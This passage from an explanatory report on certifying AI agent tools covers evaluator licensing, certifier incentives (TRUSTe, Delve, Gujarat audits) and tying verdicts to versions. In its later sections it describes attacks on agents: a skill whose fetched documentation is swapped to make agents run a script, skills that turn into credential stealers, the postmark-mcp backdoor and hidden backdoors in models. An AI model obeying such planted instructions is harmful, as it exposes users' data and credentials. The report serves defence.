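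Evaluators would also have limited influence under Anthropic's draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This would reduce the protection a company gets from a lenient evaluator's approval, but also the weight of a careful evaluator's warning.

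Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates criticised it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A company spokesperson called the bill's proposals "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some other criticisms. Neither the spokesperson's defence nor Cimino's remark about state laws explains the lack of licences.

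Licensing also has risks, however. Hashim sees the draft as an attempt by a company that the executive branch has targeted to protect itself. A government that controlled licences could withdraw them from evaluators whose findings it disliked, or delay a company's models by refusing to license anyone to assess them. Licences could also keep out new evaluators when the field needs many more, or require methods that soon become outdated.

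Brundage and colleagues propose an arrangement that would avoid some of these problems. People who work in AI evaluation would set up an accreditation scheme, and a non-profit body would oversee the auditors. This body would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Officials could still use their power to approve standards to pressure the body, but they wouldn't decide each auditor's case.

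The case for some entry requirement is stronger than the case for registration alone. Anthropic's draft doesn't license evaluators, so one who approved every model, or even invented the evidence, would have no licence to lose. The risk of political interference is a good reason to keep licensing decisions away from the executive branch, but not to let evaluators vouch for themselves.

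## Choosing, paying and checking the certifier

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. The people who will rely on the certificate have no say in either decision. Certifiers therefore have a reason to be lenient, and there is evidence that some have been.

### Why lenient certifiers win business

The economist Edelman (2006) described a simple version of the problem, in which a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Many auditors instead charge for their work whether or not the client passes. That helps, but a client who fails can still hire another auditor the next year. If a client pays $10,000 a year and would have stayed for four more years, honestly failing that client costs the auditor $40,000 in lost fees.

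Publishers can also apply to several certifiers, and they don't have to mention any rejections. Applying to five gives a publisher five chances of a mistaken approval, much like resubmitting a rejected skill.

Protecting its reputation gives a certifier a reason to be strict, since nobody will pay for a certificate that customers no longer believe. But customers may take years to find out that a certifier is unreliable. Edelman suggests that a certifier's first, trustworthy members can lend credibility to worse ones who join later.

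It is hard to make users pay instead, because everyone can use a verdict for free once it is public, so each user would rather wait for someone else to pay for it. A marketplace could pay, but it gains from listing more tools, so it has a reason to want them to pass. Most schemes will probably keep taking money from the companies they examine, so the way that money reaches the examiner matters a lot.

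### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay, for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others. He looked up the ratings of about 529,000 of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a separate email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

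SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

The approval formula given earlier assumes that every tool goes through review. In a voluntary scheme it also matters who applies. Edelman shows that a seal is good news about a site only if

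P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. An untrustworthy site may have more to gain from a seal than a famous one. If untrustworthy sites are three times as likely to apply, a reviewer has to pass trustworthy applicants at more than three times the rate of untrustworthy ones before sites with the seal are more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

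TRUSTe doesn't seem to have been very strict. According to Edelman, it relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that all the others had to make changes before receiving one. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is a fair point about scope, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but few visitors would have known that when they saw the seal. Edelman had a conflict of interest because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

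A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better on the same data, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, or 1%. The numbers are too small to show that its members were safer than average, and among sites with downloads or forms the estimate suggested they were less safe. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, since they first had to join a local Better Business Bureau. It issued only 631 seals, compared with TRUSTe's 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. It had a backlog and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

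TRUSTe also skipped some of the reviews it had promised. It said on its website that it rechecked certified companies every year, but in November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The case was settled, so no court ruled on it, but TRUSTe (2014) acknowledged that it had not completed the yearly reviews for clients with multi-year contracts. It said the missed reviews were less than 10% of those scheduled. Clients who had already paid for several years had little reason to ask about a missed review.

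TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) approved the final order in March of that year. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process and requires the company to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. Several organisations called the terms too lenient in Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Children’s, and Privacy Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement*. The payment looks small next to the fees, but the order also exposed TRUSTe to penalties of up to $16,000 for each future violation.

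### The Delve affair

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. It also introduces customers to auditors who sign the audit reports, but doesn't sign them itself. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. It soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* announced Delve's largest known investment.

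In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public and that Delve was faking the reports. Kaushik confirmed to customers that the spreadsheet had been public, blamed human error and described the linked files as drafts. He denied that Delve was faking reports.

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to work for a company that had used Delve's services, published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files. The main allegations appear below beside the replies in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and in a later statement by its chief executive, Kaushik, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

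| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | One sentence appears in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports | Platforms use fixed sets of controls, so overlap is normal |
| Test results | All 259 Type 2 reports have the same tests and conclusions | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Timing | Drafts held the auditor's verdict before customers had described their systems | Customers edit a draft, then auditors do their tests |
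| Evidence | Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened | The minutes are templates for customers to adapt |
| Auditors | Firms based in India signed whatever Delve sent | The firms are independent and accredited, and customers may choose others |
| Origin of the files | Delve left them open to the public | An attacker posing as a customer copied them |

The 493 reports are weaker evidence than they seem. The shared sentence, about security software on employees' devices, comes from the part of a SOC 2 report in which a company describes its own systems. Every customer who accepted the same template would have that sentence in its report.

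The identical test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports state that the auditor couldn't test how the company announces changes among its key staff, because no significant change had occurred. DeepDelver puts the usual observation period at three months. Even if each company had a 95% chance of going three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. Every report also states that no customer had left the company, and the same word is missing from every report's conclusion about security incidents.

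Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions while the spaces for the customer's description, network diagram and signature were still empty. Someone had typed "sdf" as a company name in the spreadsheet, apparently as a test, and it appeared in the resulting draft.

Delve's reply explains why different companies would have the same controls, but not why they would all get the same results. Delve itself says that customers receive a draft report before the auditors test anything. The drafts alone don't prove that the auditors did no work. DeepDelver shows draft and final versions for two companies, reports that only the auditor's signature had changed, and asserts the same of the rest. An investigator could settle this by asking the auditors for their working papers, which should record what they tested and when.

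Delve's tone changed over the following weeks. It announced that it would offer customers free repeat audits, free penetration tests (in which specialists try to break in) and letters from their auditors. Kaushik then apologised for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standards. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data and fabricated claims, though the files could be genuine even if they were stolen.

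Customers reacted in different ways. Scape published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) the day it learned of the allegations, saying that its security controls existed independently of Delve and that it was confident in them. DeepDelver's company had already taken down its public security page and stopped relying on Delve. Kaushik wrote that a significant number of customers were working with Delve on repeat audits and penetration tests.

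DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that the investors were quiet at first. It also describes a second DeepDelver post, on 28 March, based on material from a Delve employee. Around 3 April the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly said he had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down.

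Captain Compliance links Y Combinator's decision to a separate accusation, that Delve had sold another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own. Kaushik replies that the software's licence allowed commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt it. Y Combinator's decision is not a finding about the audits, and The Tech's 9 April account mentions no court or regulatory ruling on any of the allegations.

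If DeepDelver's account is accurate, it also shows why such a scheme could last. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When DeepDelver's company considered a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a penetration test. A director of one of the audit firms later offered DeepDelver both audits for under $2,000. According to DeepDelver, the company knew its security documents were wrong but kept quiet and used them to win contracts.

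Many buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, but others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company had no good answer and lost several deals. Those buyers learned more from that one request than from the report. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on similar reports. Corporate Compliance Insights supports asking Delve's customers for independent verification before trusting their reports.

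### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The cases of TRUSTe and Delve can't show whether paying examiners differently would have helped. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an auditor every year, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, they made several changes:

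1. The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, so the plants passed without their results looking suspiciously low.

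The changes made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the earlier false reports came from the incentives more than from incompetence or a few dishonest firms.

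The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, for instance, since an auditor could still save time by inventing numbers. The reports also went to a regulator that could close plants, and more honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had been able to act on them.

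### What an AI scheme could copy

Random assignment would be easiest in a marketplace for skills or plugins, where every submission already passes through one queue. The publisher could pay the marketplace a flat fee, and the marketplace could pick an examiner at random from a list of qualified firms. AIUC, which accredits the auditors for its agent certificate, could do the same. An agent that handles medical records may need a specialist, but the scheme could still choose one at random.

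It is easier to repeat an examination of a skill than of a chimney, because a hash proves that the second examiner has the same files as the first. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor can always say that the plant was cleaner last month. A hosted model poses a similar problem, because its provider may have replaced it between the two tests.

Repeat checks deter an examiner only if they are common enough or the penalty is large enough. Let *G* be what the examiner gains from a false approval, *q* the chance of a repeat check, *c* the chance that the check exposes the problem and *L* the loss if it does. Cheating doesn't pay when

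*q* × *c* × *L* > *G*.

An auditor who would lose $40,000 in future fees by failing a client needs a larger expected penalty to be deterred from passing it falsely. If the scheme rechecks 5% of certificates and catches 80% of the false ones it rechecks, the penalty has to exceed $1 million. Rechecking 25% lowers that to $200,000, which is still as much as TRUSTe paid in total for more than 1,000 missed reviews. Exclusion from the scheme might be a more realistic threat to a small audit firm than a fine.

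Paying examiners for accuracy is harder. If 1 in 300 skills is malicious, as in ESET's collection, an examiner who approves everything without looking is right 99.7% of the time. A marketplace could secretly add known malicious skills to the examiners' queues and base part of their pay on how many they catch. It would also have to penalize false alarms, or examiners could earn that pay by rejecting everything unusual.

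The regulator's authority is the hardest part to copy. Plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but most AI certificates are voluntary, so a company that dislikes randomly chosen examiners can buy a certificate from a scheme that lets it choose. The reform would therefore need support from organizations whose approval companies want, such as a large marketplace, an insurer or a group of major customers. These organizations would have to refuse certificates from examiners the applicant had picked.

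A weaker rule would forbid fees that depend on the result, as Anthropic's draft bill does for evaluators of leading AI companies. This addresses the problem Edelman described in 2006, but not the incentive created by the $40,000 in future fees. A long contract that the client can't cancel after a bad result would weaken that incentive, though TRUSTe's missed reviews show that the examiner may then neglect the work. The client can also choose a different examiner when the contract ends.

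### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body reviews a certifier's procedures and files and watches some of its audits before accrediting it for a standard such as ISO 27001. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others.

In the United States, state boards license the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports. These firms also undergo *peer review*, usually every three years, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their engagements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants runs the main programme. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer faces the same incentive problem as the firm, although a committee has to accept the result.

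Both systems have trouble detecting an auditor who keeps tidy records of work that never took place, because a reviewer who reads the file still sees a test, a date and a conclusion. Somebody has to go back to the client and repeat the test to find out whether the first one happened, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Comparing a firm's reports with each other would also help. DeepDelver found the repeated conclusions with a text search, which an accreditation body could run on every report a firm issues.

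Government approval doesn't guarantee that a certifier is reliable either. The FTC had approved TRUSTe to run a programme through which companies could show that they followed the US children's online privacy law. New York's attorney general later alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of its 32 customers' websites for other companies' tracking software (Hunton, 2017). TRUSTe settled in April 2017, two years after the FTC's final order had increased TRUSTe's reporting duties.

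To check a certifier's accreditation, a customer should look it up in the accreditation body's own directory and confirm that it covers the relevant standard, because an accreditation for ISO 27001 doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001. For a SOC 2 report, the customer should look up the licence of the firm that issued it and ask for the firm's latest peer review.

### Who pays for a wrong certificate

Certifiers usually try to avoid liability for wrong approvals. Edelman reports that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its seals and that BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability. At the time, a wrong approval earned a certifier a fee and cost it almost nothing. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care.

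The litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how uncertain such liability can be. PIP had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. When French inspectors discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had already received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system for years. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland argued that it too was a victim of the fraud.

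Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left damages to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. In 2020, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another PIP case that patients could in principle claim damages from a negligent certifier.

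A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the discovery, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered the company to pay 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each, or €60 million in total.

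The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices, and certifiers must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The 2017 ruling suggests that the duties of a certifier of AI tools may depend heavily on what the scheme's rules explicitly require. If the rules require only a review of documents, an injured user may struggle to show that the certifier should have run the tool.

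People harmed by a security failure are also likely to first sue the company that held their data. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) blames a breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, partly on Mercor's trust in a compliance start-up. But in the class action *Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed on 1 April 2026, Lisa Gill accuses Mercor of lacking basic protections.

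Full liability for every missed attack would probably drive most certifiers of AI tools out of business. A certifier that charges $5,000 per review would need the fees from 12,000 reviews to cover a $60 million judgment. A narrower promise would be easier to insure and enforce. The certifier could list the steps it takes for each certificate, such as running the tool or repeating the review every year, and agree to pay users a fixed sum if it skipped one. Under such an agreement, TRUSTe would have owed users money for more than 1,000 missed reviews, and they wouldn't have had to prove that a particular website had harmed them.

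## Making sure the approved version is the one that runs

Even a strict and honest certifier's verdict can become outdated, because it covers one version of a tool on one day. This can happen in four ways. The publisher can update the tool. Somebody can change material that the tool fetches from elsewhere while it runs. Someone new can gain control of the tool. Attackers can find a method that the certifier's standard didn't cover, which makes the verdict outdated even though the tool hasn't changed.

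### An update: postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to it published postmark-mcp, an MCP server that agents could use to send email, on npm, the JavaScript registry. The developer had copied code from Postmark's own project on GitHub. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every message. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

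The developer uploaded the Postmark-MCP package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025) and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). Those dates don't fit the account from Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, which describes 15 clean versions that developers came to rely on and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. A certifier could have correctly approved the newest version on 16 September, but that approval would not have covered the version released the next day.

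Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the server. It calls this a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth of them in use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation may have made several of them.

Checking the publisher's identity could have warned users in this case, because Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm. It would not have helped anyone who knew the package was unofficial but trusted its developer, who used his real name and had other legitimate projects.

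Attackers have done the same with skills as others did with badged browser extensions. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, found copies of existing skills on skills.sh under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect passwords and keys. Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills, though one person can account for several installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents.

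### Content from elsewhere: AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test of how far a skill could spread if its own files contained no malicious code. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. One setup step had the agent read the Stitch documentation at a given address, treat it as authoritative and install whatever was missing without bothering the user. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product that changes often. The only thing wrong was the address, which contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR, not Google.

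The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the address first led to the real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR got the skill into a popular collection on GitHub and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that directed the agent to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

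AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own marketplace when it published the figure. The evidence for the method is better, because Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill file still publicly available on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

A hash would not have exposed the swap, because no byte of the skill had changed. A publisher can avoid the problem by copying the documentation into the package, so that the certifier examines it and the hash covers it. This doesn't work for Ledger Tidy, which needs current tax rates. But its script could read the rates as numbers and pass only those to the model, so that the intruder's instruction to send the invoices to another address would never reach it. An intruder could still enter a false tax rate, but that is a smaller problem, and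 an accountant might notice it.

### A change of control: abandoned addresses and break-ins

Some marketplaces store only a link to each skill's GitHub repository, and the installer downloads the files from there. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. GitHub prevents this only for repositories with enough downloads.

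Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven repositories open to such a takeover. The researchers registered and kept the available account names so that no attacker could take them, but did not replace any skills. Most of these skills had few users. The median on skills.sh was 25 downloads, although one skill had 2,032. They checked only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so they may have missed others.

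AIR's *Plugin4Shell* gives much larger figures from the company's own research, with 925 skills taken over through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected. Its summary doesn't make clear how many of the skills, if any, were taken over by criminals and how many by AIR as a demonstration.

Attackers can also break into a repository while its owner is still using it. In November 2026 AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that spread password-stealing software through fake skills and other programs. AIR linked 487 repositories to it, including 20 legitimate developers' repositories that the attackers had broken into, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). Another 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills.

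Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep a fixed copy of each skill and distribute it themselves, as ClawHub does. An attacker who takes over the skill's original address can't change what users download. The copy doesn't protect against someone who buys or steals the publisher's marketplace account and submits an update. A certifier should therefore treat a new owner as a new publisher, and shouldn't review the first update more lightly because the old owner had a good record.

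### New attacks on an unchanged tool

A scanner can detect only the techniques its developers have prepared it for. When Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several scanners in June 2026, it gave their developers new techniques to look for. Any skill that passed before the developers updated their scanners has not been checked with the current version, even if its files have not changed.

Old scan results can stay on display for a long time. AIR reports that on 26 November, skills.sh still listed one of the fake TrojanPony skills with three passed scans. Faisal (2026), in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*, explains that the fakes did the job they advertised while a genuine, signed program from another product loaded the attackers' code. The scans may have been wrong from the start rather than become outdated later, but a user can't tell which from the listing.

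When a certifier improves its scanner, it has to run the new version on tools it has already approved as well as on new submissions. ClawHub rescans approved tools daily with VirusTotal. If the certifier records the scanner's version with each verdict, it can find the verdicts that predate an improvement.

### How to tie a verdict to a version

The certifier, the publisher and the user's software all have to do their part if a verdict is to apply only to the version that the certifier examined:

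1. **Hash the whole package.** The certifier lists every file with its hash, including scripts, settings and the exact versions of outside libraries, and then hashes the list. If it left out one script, somebody could change that script without affecting the result.
2. **Write down the scope.** Besides the version, standard and date, the certifier lists anything it did not examine. If it tested a skill with a language model, it also names the model.
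3. **Sign the hash and the scope together.** The certifier puts both in one statement and signs that.
4. **Pin the version.** The marketplace or the user's company records the approved hash as the only one to install.
5. **Check what arrived.** The user's software verifies the signature, computes the hash of the installed files and refuses to run them if it differs from the approved one.

Step 3 matters because a certifier may offer both a quick scan and a full review. If it signed the hash and the scope separately, a dishonest publisher could pair the scope statement from one tool's full review with the hash of a tool that had only a quick scan, and both signatures would be valid.

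Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that in September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw in which four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, did not complete the last step, the hash comparison. By 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, but Copilot had no fix and Gemini CLI was not going to get one, according to Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*. Until an agent was fixed, pins such as those in Anthropic's community marketplace gave its users less protection than they appeared to. A company that reviews its own plugins can reduce its dependence on the agent by comparing the hashes itself after installation.

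Pinning also blocks security fixes. Someone pinned to version 2.3 avoids the malicious version 2.4 but also misses the fix in version 2.5. In addition, the signature on an old version stays valid after a flaw is found in it, so an attacker could offer that version to users as if it were current. Software can prevent this by remembering the highest version number it has seen and rejecting anything lower.

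### Signed manifests and signed models

The fullest proposal for skills comes from a developer of agent software. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, describes a *manifest*, a file that lists a skill's capabilities, version and signer. A single signature covers the manifest and the skill's contents, so nobody can change either one alone. The manifest also records how thoroughly someone has checked the skill:

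| Level | What someone has done | When the agent must ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing beyond signing | Before every action it can't undo |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouched for its list of capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests designed to make it misbehave | As for "declared", with an automatic check of its actions |
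| Formal | Software has proved that the skill stays within the list | As for "tested" |

Metere calls the top level an aspiration. Under the proposal, an agent can't raise a skill's level at runtime, and a skill that changes must be verified again before the next session. The unverified level is useful because it distinguishes a valid signature from evidence about behaviour.

Remote MCP servers need a different arrangement, since the user has no files to hash. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that each server publish a small signed document at a standard address. The agent's software checks the signature against its own list of trusted keys before using any of the server's tools. It also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and blocks the others. For example, a company could let its agent search a Gmail account and draft messages but not delete anything,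 even if the server offers a tool for deleting. Metere reports that the system blocked every forged document and disguised tool name in the developer's own tests.

This would have done little against postmark-mcp. The tool was meant to send email, so it would have been on the permitted list, and its name didn't change when the developer added the hidden copy. The signed document contains a version number but no hash of the server's code, so an operator could change the code without changing the document. Metere says the system doesn't stop an approved server from misusing the tools it has permission to offer, and leaves ways to show that a document is recent, and to revoke it, for future work.

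A server can also change a tool's description after approval. It may show harmless descriptions when the agent first asks for the list of tools, then change what a tool requires before the agent calls it. The agent's software could save a hash of the approved descriptions and stop if they change. That would catch a changed description, but not new code behind the same description.

A shared package format would make signing easier to adopt. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor code editor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for bundles of skills and MCP settings, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). If several agents accept the same bundle, a certifier can hash it once for all of them. Behavioural test results would still depend on the agent and the model.

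Publishers can sign downloadable models in much the same way. A large model usually consists of many files of weights, so the publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Users can then detect whether someone has replaced the weights after publication. The signature doesn't show what the model learned in training. Metere cites research showing that attackers can hide backdoors in signed code-writing models and evade strong automated detection.

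Many people run compressed copies of models to save memory. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but a certifier would need to test the copy before applying the original verdict to it, because compression can also change the model's behaviour.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

*Hardware attestation* could provide some of the missing evidence about remote servers. Some processors can run a program in an area of memory that the computer's operator can't read or alter. As the code loads, the processor computes what is in effect a hash of it and signs that hash with a key protected by the hardware. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's published keys, then compares the hash with the one the certifier approved. If they match, the user has evidence that the remote server is running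 the approved code.

Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is safe. If postmark-mcp 1.0.16 had run on hardware that supports attestation, the attestation would have correctly identified the version, and the server would still have copied every email. Attestation is useful only alongside a good review of the code.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source program that uses this technique. It sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against a written policy and keeps signed records of what it allowed. An outsider can confirm which policy the program applied without trusting the company that ran it. For now, the attestation covers only this gateway and not the tool server's replies, which could still come from unreviewed code.

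Siddique also warns that researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could sign a false report about what a machine was running. The attack requires physical possession of the machine, so it is a smaller worry if a tool's publisher rents space from a large cloud company. If the publisher owns the machine, the publisher is best placed to carry out the attack, even though it is the party the user wants to check.

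### How often to review again

Suppose a publisher updates a tool every 10 days and a certifier reviews it once a year. The certifier examines only one of about 36 versions released that year. Users who always install the latest version run the reviewed one for 10 days out of 365, or 2.7% of the time.

A slow review makes this worse. If updates come every *u* days, reviews start every *r* days on the newest version, and each review takes *t* days, the verdict matches the latest version for a share of the time equal to

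(*u* − *t*) / *r*, when *t* is less than *u*.

A four-day review lowers the share from 2.7% to 1.6%. A review that takes 10 days or more is never current, because the publisher has replaced the version by the time the verdict arrives.

Users could instead stay on the reviewed version for the whole year. The verdict would always apply to the version they run, but they would miss 35 updates, including any security fixes. More frequent review reduces both problems, but the certifier still has to decide which changes to review.

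To illustrate how the options differ, suppose that a review takes two hours and catches 90% of malicious versions. Suppose also that one of the 36 versions, picked at random, adds malicious code that stays in every later version, and that an automatic filter marks six versions a year as risky, with an 80% chance of marking the malicious one.

| Policy | Reviewer's time per year | Chance of catching the malicious version before release | If nobody examines it then |
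|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 hours | 2.5% | Next review after six months on average |
| Every three months | 8 hours | 10% | Next review after six or seven weeks on average |
| Risky changes only | 12 hours | 72% | No review until another change looks risky |
| Every change | 72 hours | 90% | Does not arise |
| Risky changes, plus every three months | 20 hours | 74% | Next review after six or seven weeks on average |

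The last policy looks like the best trade-off for most tools. It catches most of what reviewing every change would catch, with less than a third of the work, and the scheduled reviews limit how long a filter mistake can last. A tool that can send money or read medical records probably justifies reviewing every change.

The table overstates how well scheduled reviews work, because attackers don't act at random times. A publisher who knows when the next review is due can wait until it is over to change the tool, much as PIP hid its industrial silicone before announced visits. The certifier should keep the dates secret and vary them.

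A filter can flag an update as risky if it adds a new email address, web address, permission or outside library, or if the owner has changed. The size of a change is a poor guide, since the harmful change to postmark-mcp was a single line that added an email address. In a skill, any change to the instructions may matter, so a language model has to compare the old text with the new. The filter should also compare each version with the last one a person reviewed, rather than the one just before it, because an attacker could spread a harmful change over several updates that each look trivial.

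Automated checks are cheap enough to run on every version. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to check whether suspicious skills fitted the projects around them, for about one cent each. Of the repositories with suspicious skills in their sample, 47.4% had changed within the past week. Checking that share of a 60,000-skill marketplace automatically would cost about $280 a week. Human review would take about 450 full-time staff at 38 minutes per skill, the rate implied by Liu, Wang and colleagues' labelling. Both estimates are probably too high, since a change to a repository doesn't always affect the skill inside it.

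The price was low partly because Holzbauer and colleagues gave the model at most 100 lines from each of three project files. The backdoor in postmark-mcp was on line 231, so a check limited to the first 100 lines of that file would have missed it.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

A hosted model is harder to track than any of these tools, because customers have no files to hash and no list of changes to send to a reviewer. The provider can change the weights, a safety filter, or the hidden instructions sent with each request. Marlow's customers might see no update to its invoice agent even though the model inside it had changed several times.

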